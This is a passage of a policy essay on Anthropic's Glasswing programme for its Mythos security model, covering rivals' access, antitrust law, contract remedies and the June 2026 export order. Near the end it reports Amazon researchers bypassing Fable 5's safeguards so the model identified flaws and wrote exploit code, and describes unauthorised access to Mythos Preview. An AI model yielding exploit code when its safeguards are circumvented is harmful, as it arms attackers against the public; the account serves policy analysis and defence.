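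Anthropic also has a simpler, commercial reason for the restriction. It sells models, and a competitor that can't use the best one has to work harder to match it. Anthropic is open about this motive. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it restricts some requests partly because its terms forbid customers to create competing AI systems, a ban it described as standard in the industry. Its developer documentation attributes the "frontier_llm" refusals to its commercial terms and doesn't mention danger. A heading in the system card also calls the first version "competitive use safeguards".

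Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, told followers that the secret version strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic used its best model for its own frontier research while denying others that use. He said the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would have more power over it.

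Howard proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else should be free to. Other companies could then use the model to build a better one, so the frontier could still advance, although Howard thought the proposal would stop it "by definition". The proposal would do more to spread power than to slow AI development. Howard's complaint about Anthropic is stronger, because a company that worries about the pace of AI development would be more convincing if it accepted the same limit itself.

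The two motives can coexist. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argued that Anthropic may legitimately stop others from using Fable or Mythos to build frontier models, whether for competitive reasons, protective ones or both, and that the serious mistake was doing it secretly. Anthropic does seem entitled to set these limits, but that doesn't make them good safety policy. The filters apply equally to careful and reckless competitors, which fits a commercial rule better than a rule about safeguards.

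Anthropic's motive also affects whether it may search its records for signs that a rival is building on Mythos. When it began requiring those records, Anthropic promised not to use them for "any non-safety-related purpose", which would rule out searching them for commercial reasons.

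## Whether rivals can be kept out

A developer that excluded rivals from its programme would not have to search their records or check where their engineers had copied its model's answers. But those rivals maintain much of the software that most needs fixing. Competition law also limits exclusion, mainly when several companies decide on it together.

### What excluding Google would have left unscanned

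Google's Chrome is the world's most popular browser and its Android system runs most smartphones, so a serious flaw in either can endanger billions of people. Much of the code for both is public, and others could have searched that part even if Anthropic had left Google out of Glasswing in April. Microsoft would have had its own reasons to look for flaws in Chrome's public code, because it builds its Edge browser from the same code. Anthropic also let the 40 or so organisations outside the launch group scan open-source systems as well as their own.

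Gmail, Google's search engine and the systems that keep Google Cloud customers' data separate run on private code, so nobody outside Google could have searched them properly. An outsider can only probe them over the internet, with Google's permission, and would miss much of what a model finds by reading the source code.

Excluding a rival can also delay fixes for the flaws the model finds. If Microsoft had reported 200 flaws in the code that Chrome shares with Edge, Google would still have had to confirm them, check the patches and send them to Chrome's users. Google would have done this more slowly without the model, and by June Anthropic considered these steps the slowest part of the work.

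Excluding Google would do less harm now, because it has had its own security models since July and could scan Gmail with Gemini. It would miss only the flaws that Mythos finds and Gemini doesn't. A developer has the most to protect when its model is far ahead, but that is also when excluding rivals leaves the most flaws unfound.

### Rivals as hosts and shareholders

If Anthropic barred Google from membership but kept selling Mythos through Google's cloud, Google would still run the model for other members, but its own engineers could not use it. To keep Mythos away from Google altogether, Anthropic would have to withdraw it from that cloud and ask the members who use it there to move elsewhere.

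Several rivals also own part of Anthropic. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in November 2025. These four large investments are public knowledge. Techrights (2026), a campaigning blog, repeated a claim that five launch partners were investors, but it is a weak source for the exact number. A shareholder loses money if it damages Anthropic, which is some protection against misuse. But Anthropic would find it hard to turn away a company whose money and computing power it needs. There is no public evidence that any investor demanded membership.

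### What a barred company would still receive

A barred company would still benefit from repairs to software that everyone uses. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers of both projects have patched these flaws. Meta was not among the named launch partners, but it handles huge amounts of video on Linux servers, so it gained from the repairs.

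More such repairs should follow, because open-source maintainers have the model too. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, welcomed this on its behalf in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. A barred company may also buy security software from CrowdStrike or network equipment from Cisco, both members. Since May, members have been free to warn the barred company about flaws they find. Unless Anthropic refused to sell to it at all, the company could also scan its own code with Claude Security, which runs on Mythos.

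Excluding a rival would therefore mainly stop it from querying Mythos directly and using the model to build exploits. This would protect Anthropic from some of the copying and study described earlier.

### A developer that decides alone

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) for companies that are not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court held that even a monopolist normally has no duty to help its competitors.

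The best-known exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its lift tickets to the smaller one even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because the evidence suggested that it had given up sales to hurt a competitor.

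Courts read this exception narrowly. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for Apple against AliveCor, whose heart-monitoring software depended on data from the Apple Watch. Apple had changed the way the watch calculated heart rate and stopped sharing the old data. The court treated this as a refusal to deal and found that no exception applied, according to Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues in *Antitrust Antidote*. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based.

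Under these rules, Anthropic could almost certainly have left Google out in April. It had never sold Mythos to Google, so there was no earlier relationship to end. A plaintiff would also have to prove monopoly power, which the law firm Farella Braun + Martel says requires a market share of at least 65%. Anthropic's share would be hard to calculate because OpenAI had started its own programme in February.

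Expelling Google now would look slightly more like *Aspen Skiing*, because Anthropic would be ending months of paid use. But Anthropic could cite a breach of its terms or a security concern, and Google would struggle to show that the expulsion made business sense only as a way to harm Google.

Excluded companies sometimes argue instead that a monopolist controls an "essential facility", which competitors cannot do without. The Ninth Circuit seemed to accept that such an exception exists, which troubles Wong-Ervin and colleagues. They argue that determined rivals can usually find a way around the facility, especially in fast-moving technologies. A small security firm could not train a model like Mythos, but it could go to another developer, such as Google, which has its own security models. When Glasswing launched with no named members from Australia or New Zealand, IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut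 Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* pointed readers to OpenAI.

A developer has less freedom to restrict whom its customers deal with. Farella Braun + Martel's *Antitrust Fights Loom as Companies Seek to Protect Platforms* describes a dispute between property-listing sites in which the Ninth Circuit held that a monopolist's attempt to limit third parties' dealings with its rivals is not a mere refusal to deal. If Anthropic admitted CrowdStrike on condition that CrowdStrike stop using OpenAI's models, *Colgate* would help Anthropic much less. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms do not appear to contain such a condition.

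### When competitors decide together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, covers agreements. According to Lawfare, courts treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can fall under either rule. Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026) calls the per se rule on boycotts the most confused area of antitrust doctrine. Two Supreme Court cases are the best guide for a programme like Glasswing.

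In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), a news agency owned by its member newspapers had rules that made it much harder for those newspapers' competitors to join. The Supreme Court struck the rules down. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member. The Court did not treat the expulsion as illegal per se, because the cooperative had not been shown to have market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed.

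Suppose a small browser maker applies to Glasswing and doesn't get in. The legal risk depends on who made the decision:

| What happened | Probable treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Anthropic refused the applicant on its own | An ordinary choice of customers |
| Google asked Anthropic to refuse, and Anthropic agreed | An agreement, which a court would probably judge under the rule of reason |
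| Google and Microsoft agreed with each other to demand the refusal | Probably a group boycott and illegal per se, since both make browsers |
| Members voted to refuse | Close to *Associated Press*, and worse if members needed Mythos in order to compete |

Developers could also break antitrust law by coordinating their programmes. They can legally copy one another's early-access policies, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to release a security model more widely for three months, they would jointly be restricting supply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that such an agreement could be illegal per se, even if its aim were to keep the models away from Chinese laboratories.

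### European law is less friendly to refusals

In the European Union, a company with a dominant position has more duties to its competitors. The traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing access is unlawful only if the access is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, and the refusal has no objective justification. A security vendor shut out of Glasswing would probably fail this test, because it could use another developer's model.

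In 2025, the same court made some refusals easier to challenge. Google had declined to let an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that a refusal can be unlawful even if access is not indispensable, provided the dominant company developed its platform for others to use. Google could still refuse if making the app work would compromise security or was technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to do so within a reasonable time and could charge a fair price.

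A vendor could argue that Mythos is such a platform, since Anthropic sells access to it and wants other companies to build on it. Anthropic would reply that the ruling was about connecting an app to an open platform, and Mythos was never open. It would also have a strong security justification, though slightly different from Google's, because the danger is to the public rather than the platform. The vendor would first have to prove that Anthropic is dominant. If it did, Anthropic would be safer with published criteria and a working application process than with April's private selection.

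Anthropic could also be liable for what members do to other companies. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) explains that an AI provider may be liable if it knowingly helps others break competition law, even in a market where it sells nothing. If browser makers used Glasswing's meetings to agree on prices for business customers, and Anthropic knew, it could not defend itself by saying it doesn't make browsers.

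### Singh's case against Glasswing

Two weeks after Glasswing's launch, the antitrust expert Madhavi Singh argued in *ProMarket* that the project risked violating Section 1. She said it might be an illegal group boycott, because its members had a powerful tool that their competitors could not get. She also said that dozens of powerful companies were exchanging technical information in private, which could lead them to align their behaviour at outsiders' expense.

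Her boycott argument depends on a "collective decision" to exclude outsiders, but the public evidence suggests that Anthropic decides who gets access. Anthropic wrote at launch that it had extended access to the additional organisations, and it now runs the application process. According to DigitalToday, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the company had received many requests and was hiring people to manage the programme. Nothing public shows members voting on applicants or vetoing them.

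Each member has a contract with Anthropic, so Section 1 is relevant. But the Supreme Court held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule on boycotts requires an agreement between direct competitors. A contract to supply Mythos to CrowdStrike is between a supplier and a customer. Singh would have a much better case if private documents showed that CrowdStrike had joined on condition that Anthropic keep a competitor out.

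Singh's account of the competitive harm is more persuasive than her account of the agreement. She expected Google to secure its browser before its competitors could, leaving them more exposed once everyone had a similar model. Browsers turned out to be a poor example, because Mozilla also had access and used Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and smaller browsers built on Chrome's public code can take Google's patches. Her other example was CrowdStrike, whose smaller competitors were left out and had no comparable way to share in its advantage. Anthropic did not publish detailed criteria for access to Mythos until October.

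She also worried that Anthropic might be exaggerating the danger, as critics said OpenAI had done with its early model GPT-2 in 2019. The flaws in Firefox make the danger hard to dismiss. In *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee passed on another suspicion, that Anthropic may simply have lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Graham said that cost was "not a decisive factor". A shortage would be a lawful reason to limit sales, but it would weaken Anthropic's claim to have acted only for safety.

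No antitrust lawyer appears to have published a direct reply to Singh, but several disagree with parts of her reasoning in more general discussions. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts opposed a special exemption for AI safety agreements, and some thought courts could handle legitimate cooperation under the rule of reason. One expert whose view was closer to Singh's pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

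The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow the release of new abilities, which are riskier than sharing a security tool. If those experts are right that ordinary law can deal with such agreements, it can deal with Glasswing too. Singh has identified a real risk for a programme whose members choose each other, but on the public facts Glasswing does not seem to be such a programme.

### What members may tell each other

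Singh's second accusation doesn't depend on who chose the members. Anthropic announced that partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Whether this is lawful depends on what they share. For example, Google may tell Microsoft about a flaw in code both companies use, but it should not disclose what it plans to charge for a new security product.

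Congress protected the first kind of exchange in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Under the act, indicators include information needed to identify a security vulnerability, so a report of the OpenBSD flaw should qualify, and a patch should qualify as a defensive measure. The exemption does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. It therefore resolves much of Singh's complaint about information, but does not address her complaint about exclusion.

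Some useful conversations fall outside the act. Members might compare how well Mythos performs against Gemini, or which kinds of code it handles badly, which is information about competing products as much as about threats. Just Security considers the act a poor fit for newer dangers such as distillation, and AI companies have been cautious about discussing them. The day before Glasswing's launch, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's director later testified that members had discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it.

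The exemption is also about to expire. Congress let the act lapse on 30 September 2025, then renewed it retroactively in a spending law that President Trump signed on 3 February, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a further stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, would not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

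If the exemption lapsed again, sharing flaws would not become illegal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that the law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and that statement still stands. But it does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so cautious lawyers might tell members to share less.

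### Asking the antitrust agencies first

Singh proposed that Glasswing ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described. She thought the process could limit how long members kept exclusive access, confine their exchanges to security risks and check that they did not use Mythos to improve their commercial products. Graham had already said that members could not use Mythos for product development or research, although Anthropic's own use had no such limits. With a government review, outsiders would not have had to rely only on Anthropic's word about the restrictions on members.

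She argued that the department could work fast, as it did when medical suppliers cooperated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Just Security counters that reviews often take months. A slow answer would have been nearly useless to Glasswing, since its members were trying to fix flaws before other companies caught up. Anthropic could have applied while starting the programme, but there is no public sign that it did.

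A letter also wouldn't stop private lawsuits. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The suit is not about Glasswing, but a security vendor left out of the programme could sue without waiting for the government.

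General guidance would help more companies than a single letter would. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and offered no replacement. On 23 February 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into what new guidance should contain.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, quoted Singh's warning about Glasswing in its response but drew almost the opposite conclusion. It wanted a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which companies could cooperate on AI security without fear of prosecution. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny protection to "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". Under that test, Anthropic would need such a justification for admitting CrowdStrike but not a similar vendor.

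The International Center for Law & Economics asked the agencies to restore a general safe harbour for collaborations whose members hold no more than 20% of the market. Glasswing would easily exceed that limit in cloud computing, where its members include the three largest companies. The centre also proposed separate protection for sharing cyber-threat intelligence, which would be more useful to Glasswing.

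The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security collaboration by late summer, according to Just Security, and experts were still asking for it in the Chamber's November survey. AI companies had annoyed officials by seeking a much broader exemption to let them agree to slow development. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity in September, and by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A narrow request about sharing security flaws deserves a better reception, but it would come from some of the same companies.

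A more specific proposal, a bipartisan bill in Congress from July, would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or coordinate a delay in releasing a model. They would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying a release, and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security's article supports the bill, but the article's authors belong to an institute that advised the sponsors. The bill would make joint early-access programmes legally safer for developers, but would not give excluded companies any right to join.

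### Why OpenAI and Meta were missing

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic refused OpenAI and Meta, never invited them, or invited them and was turned down. Singh noticed that both companies and the software company Oracle were absent, and presumed that Anthropic did not think they ran critical infrastructure. That would be a surprising judgment about Meta, because its WhatsApp service carries messages for billions of people.

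Meta may have been a member. Anthropic named its eleven launch partners but not all of the 40 or more other organisations, and members generally could not disclose their membership until May.

OpenAI was apparently not a member in April. Two days after the launch, the journalist Alex Heath asked whether OpenAI could take part. Graham said he would welcome it "in principle" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind should both be involved, whatever form Glasswing eventually took. His answer makes a permanent ban unlikely, but it does not show that Anthropic had invited OpenAI. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stay away, since it already ran a competing programme and would have had to send its private code to Anthropic.

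Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for defence, formed in July without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as Etiido Uko reported for Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by controlling access to theirs. Companies may well stay out of such groups because of their business models, even if nobody excludes them.

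### An independent body

Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Graham said Glasswing could quickly become a consortium led by a third party, with every model developer taking part.

Such a body would remove a conflict of interest. Anthropic decides whether Microsoft gets Mythos, and OpenAI decides which security vendors get its strongest model. An outside organisation could apply one set of criteria to all the developers' models and hear appeals from companies that were refused access. It might also continue if a developer lost interest. *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution*, by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, points out that Glasswing was voluntary and that nothing obliges the next developer to do the same.

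But the body could increase the antitrust risk. Anthropic is fairly safe now because it chooses its customers on its own. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sat on a board that voted on applicants, a rejected AI company could claim that its competitors had jointly shut it out, much as member newspapers shut out their rivals in *Associated Press*. In the safest design, staff who work for none of the developers or members would decide admissions under published criteria and give reasons for each refusal. Developers could advise on what their models can do without learning who had applied.

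The body would also need some power over the developers. It could decide that a small security firm deserved access to Mythos, but it could not make Anthropic grant that access unless Anthropic had promised in advance to accept such decisions. Such a promise would give up control of a valuable product, and might require Anthropic to provide it to a competitor.

So far, Anthropic has decided whom to admit, apart from the US government's role in the top tier, and it does not appear to have announced an independent body.

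## Responding to breaches and government orders

If a rival admitted as a member breaks the terms, the developer can cut off its access within minutes and without proving anything in court, but getting compensation is slow and depends on evidence that the developer may never obtain. Members can also lose access without breaking any rule, as many did in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models.

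### Six remedies

Anthropic could respond in six ways to the testing firm that said it tests banks, then asked for forty exploits for hospital equipment in a week. The responses are listed from mildest to most severe. The published terms set no timetable, so the speed given for each is an estimate.

| Remedy | What the developer must prove | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the member to explain | Nothing | Hours or days, if the member answers |
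| Narrowing access | Nothing in court, though Anthropic says it acts when it sees a violation | Minutes |
| Suspending access | The same | Minutes |
| Removing the member | The same, unless a private contract demands more | Minutes |
| Claiming indemnity | That an outsider has a claim arising from forbidden use of the member's credentials | Months or years |
| Suing for damages | A breach, a loss, and that the breach caused the loss | Usually years |

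Asking a member about a suspected breach takes little effort and may settle the matter. OpenAI can also demand documents or assurances before it lets the member continue. But asking also alerts a dishonest member, so a developer that suspects a rival should first save any of its own records that it would otherwise delete.

If the answer is unconvincing, Anthropic could move the firm down to Defense Access, which excludes exploit development. Suspension makes more sense when a thief may have the firm's login, because it stops the thief too. But it can do harm, for example if a hospital's security team loses access to the model during a break-in. None of these measures, including removal, retrieves the forty exploits.

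### Why OpenAI can suspend members so easily

OpenAI's addendum lets it take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end a member's access without a refund, and the addendum provides no notice period or appeal. OpenAI doesn't first have to show that the member broke a rule or that an exploit "enabled real harm". Because the clause covers OpenAI's business, it would also let OpenAI suspend a rival to protect its own commercial interests.

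That is a lot of power over a paying customer, but a developer needs some of it because an attacker with a stolen login could do serious damage before anyone held a hearing.

The addendum also removes the cap on a customer's liability for the security programme. Business contracts commonly cap each side's liability, often at about a year's fees. Without the cap, a firm that had paid $100,000 could owe millions. OpenAI presumably wants this because the damage from a leaked exploit does not depend on how much the customer paid.

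Members must also indemnify OpenAI, which means paying what it owes to outsiders because of their forbidden use. If a tester at a member firm lends a login to a friend who uses it to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues OpenAI and wins, the firm has to pay the damages and OpenAI's reasonable legal fees. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally make this promise. Liability is unlimited, but a small firm can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, so a company like Microsoft could have to pay more.

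But the indemnity wouldn't help OpenAI if a rival secretly trained a model on OpenAI's outputs. The loss would be OpenAI's own, and there would be no third-party claim for the rival to cover, so OpenAI would have to sue for breach of contract.

### Why damages for hidden use are hard to prove

Suppose Google secretly trained Gemini on Mythos's answers, and six months later Gemini found 30% more flaws than before. Anthropic would have to prove the copying, and most of the evidence would be inside Google. American courts can order a company to hand over documents, but a plaintiff generally has to file a plausible complaint first. Gemini's improvement alone would not make the complaint plausible, because models improve all the time.

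Anthropic would then have to estimate the harm in dollars. Google would also have bought more chips and improved its training methods during those six months, so Anthropic would need to show how much of the 30% came from Mythos, and then how many customers chose Gemini because of it. Courts don't normally award lost profits based on guesswork. Removing the cap on liability does little to solve this, because Anthropic may still recover very little for a loss that nobody can measure.

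Anthropic could instead claim the price of a licence to train on Mythos's answers as damages, but it forbids such training, so there is no obvious market price. It could also ask a court to stop Google from selling the improved Gemini. That would avoid having to measure the loss, but a judge might hesitate to take a product away from millions of users over a disputed part of its training data.

A better solution would be to agree in advance on a sum that a rival pays for each breach. American courts generally enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a punishment. The developer would still have to prove the breach, but not the loss. OpenAI's addendum contains no such sum.

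### When the threat of removal deters a member

Because compensation is so uncertain, a developer has to rely mainly on the threat of removal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that secret misuse is worth $50 million to a member and losing access would cost it $200 million. If the developer has a 20% chance of detecting the misuse, the member's expected loss is only $40 million, so it still gains by cheating. The threat deters misuse only when the chance of detection exceeds 25%, the point at which the expected loss equals the $50 million gain.

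This assumes that the member cares only about money and keeps the $50 million even if caught. The second assumption is realistic for knowledge, which a member can't give back. The calculation also assumes that the developer removes every member it catches. If it might not, the chance of detection must exceed:

gain from misuse ÷ (cost of losing access × chance that the developer removes a member it catches)

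The table keeps the gain at $50 million and changes the other two numbers, which are also invented.

| Member | Cost of losing access | Chance of removal if caught | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no good substitute | $200 million | 100% | More than 25% |
| Has a similar model of its own | $60 million | 100% | More than 83% |
| Has no good substitute, but supplies the developer's computing | $200 million | 40% | More than 62.5% |
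| Has a similar model and supplies the computing | $60 million | 40% | Impossible |

In the last case, the expected loss is only $24 million even if detection is certain. Google may be close to that position, since it has its own security models and hosts Claude. Anthropic would also find it hard to remove Amazon, which hosts Claude too. GeekWire reported in June that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. The table doesn't account for how such a stake restrains a member.

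A possible lawsuit changes the result only slightly. If the developer also had a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 million in damages from the member with no substitute, the expected penalty for a detected breach would rise by $10 million. The chance of detection needed to deter a breach would fall from 25% to about 24%.

A milder penalty may work better against a member that the developer depends on, because the developer is more likely to impose it. Suppose narrowed access would cost that member $100 million, and the developer would be 90% likely to impose it. To deter a breach, the chance of detection would then need to be about 56%, compared with 62.5% if the threat were removal.

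The same contract deters ordinary members, such as small testing firms, much more effectively than it deters Google. If misuse would earn a small firm $100,000 and removal would cost it $2 million in lost business, a detection chance just above 5% is enough to deter it.

### Breaches and removals that have become public

In the best-documented case of unauthorised access, a small group from a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked as an outside contractor for Anthropic. The group did not get in through a Glasswing member. It guessed the model's online address with the help of information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group was not using the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach about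 two weeks later.

Anthropic opened an investigation. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. A spokesperson said the breach stayed within the outside vendor's environment, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

The remedies against members would have been little use here, because the group had neither joined the programme nor taken a member's login. Anthropic had chosen its members carefully, but the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. If this group could use the model for two weeks, a rival with legitimate access and a reason to be careful would probably be harder to catch.

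SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, is the only organisation publicly known to have lost its membership, and nobody has publicly shown that it broke a rule. It joined Glasswing in early June and lost access days before the export order, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. US officials suspected it of ties to China, which it denied. Its parent group does a lot of business in China and held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier until 2009. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, citing WIRED, reported that the White House told Anthropic to cut SK Telecom off and that Anthropic did so right away.

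The dispute also damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's choice of members. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations from Anthropic. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including the Korean company. A developer can remove a member at once if the government asks, even if the member hasn't breached the terms.

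No developer appears to have publicly accused a rival member of breaking a programme's terms, or to have removed one. This is only weak evidence that rivals have followed the terms, because breaches are hard to detect and both companies would have reasons to settle a dispute privately.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

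Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To comply, Anthropic needed to know every user's nationality. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm. Knowing who Glasswing's members were was little help, because they were organisations, and an American bank may employ many foreign engineers.

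The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks early on Friday in which the administration failed to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

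### Amazon's part in the order

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that the method led Fable to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

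Amazon has not confirmed these conversations and has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

There is little evidence that Amazon was trying to sabotage a competitor. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed to the Miami Herald that the shutdown affected Amazon's own cloud business too. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. There is no public sign that Amazon broke Glasswing's terms by reporting its concerns. A developer shouldn't want a clause that forbids such reports, since members may be the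 first to find a dangerous fault. But a rival can do more damage to the developer with an honest report to the government than it could by secretly copying the model's answers.

Anthropic argued the finding was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

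On the public evidence, Anthropic seems right about the finding, but the administration had other worries. Herrera and Nolan, again citing the Post, wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. The dispute over Glasswing's growing list of members may have mattered as much as Amazon's report.

### The legal challenge

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also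 said that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce might defend the order by arguing that access to Fable amounts to releasing the technology, because users could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation even though they never receive its weights. This argument would probably fail, in the essay's view, because the export rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

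Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied directly to them. The company called the harm "existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

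The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case appears to be public. Even if Legion had a strong claim, the court was too slow to restore its access to the model during the suspension.

### How access returned

Commerce restored access in two steps. First, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". For the few days this arrangement lasted, the US government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, regardless of what Anthropic had promised its members.

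On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed export licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing and to warn it quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.

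Anthropic did not publicly punish Amazon. Instead, it invited Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help write a common scale for such bypasses, which security people call jailbreaks. Under the proposal, a jailbreak is more serious if it:

- gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't
- works for many kinds of attack
- takes little effort to turn into an attack
- is easy to find or already widely known

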